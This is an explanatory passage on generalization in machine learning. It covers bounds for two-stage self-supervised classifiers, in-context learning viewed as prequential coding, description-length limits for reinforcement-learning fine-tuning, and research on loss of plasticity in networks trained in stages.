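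Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pretraining, and one theorem shows that the complexity of the pretrained part need not matter for generalization. *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) studies image classifiers trained in two stages. Developers first train a network to represent images without using labels, then freeze it and fit a simple classifier to its output.

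The proof imagines a run in which a small share η of the training labels are random. It splits the gap between training and test accuracy into three parts, all judged by the true labels:

- The robustness gap is the training accuracy lost because of the random labels.
- The rationality gap is how much better the classifier does on training images with wrong labels than on new images.
- The memorization gap is how much better it does on the training set as a whole than on the images with wrong labels.

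The robustness and rationality gaps were usually small in experiments, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. For n images, the memorization gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where C is the complexity of the second-stage classifier alone. With 50,000 images and 5 percent random labels, a limit of 10 percentage points requires a C of about 2.5 nats. A full description of a useful classifier would be much longer. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a smaller measure, n times the mutual information between the label noise and the classifier's errors, and got non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning that changes the whole network. For that, one can start the code from the pretrained model and count only the bits that fine-tuning adds, as Donoway and colleagues do.

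A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. It predicts each example after reading the earlier ones, so its total loss over the examples is the length of a prequential code for them. Pretraining lowers this length on average, and so favours models that learn a new pattern from few examples. If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 nats, the code is 12 nats long. If the loss on a fifth example would also be 2 nats, the model has learned about 12 − 4 × 2 = 4 nats from the prompt. The calculation needs the loss on a new example because a model that can still read the original four could copy them. A change of source between prompts causes no difficulty, since every prompt starts from the same parameters.

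In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on, so that part of its data changes with every update. The problems can still come from a fixed source, which is why Zhu and colleagues could use them as the data points in their bound. The loss curve no longer gives the code length of any outside text, but the length of the trained model's description can still be limited. If a checker only marks answers right or wrong, anyone with the starting model, the problems, the training program and the random seed can regenerate every answer using at most one further bit per answer. For 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, that is at most 16,000 bits per pass, however long the answers are. Someone who also has the checker and its answer key needs no further bits, even after many passes. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that an update with very few trainable numbers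 can retain most of the benefit of this training.

### Loss of plasticity

Networks that have already trained on some data sometimes learn less well from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, trained an image network on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole training set. It reached lower test accuracy than a network trained on the whole set from the start. With the Adam optimizer, five to ten passes over the first half were enough to cause the effect, and dividing the data into more stages made it worse. Very deep and wide networks had the same problem.

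Both networks had the same architecture and finished on the same data, so a measure that depends only on those can't explain the difference. Berariu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network may settle in a narrower minimum. It already ignores many irrelevant features, so its gradients may be less noisy when the second stage begins, and with less noise it may explore less. A narrower minimum takes more precision to describe.

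This explanation would connect loss of plasticity to description length and to the volume around a solution, but they didn't measure either. Their evidence is that a learning rate ten times as high in the second stage substantially reduced the difference. That fits the explanation, but a higher learning rate also changes other things, such as how far the parameters can move from where they started. They also found that the upper layers had to be reset to remove the difference. A direct test would measure the LLC or the local volume of both networks on the full training set, at the same training loss, to check whether the pretrained network's solution is narrower.
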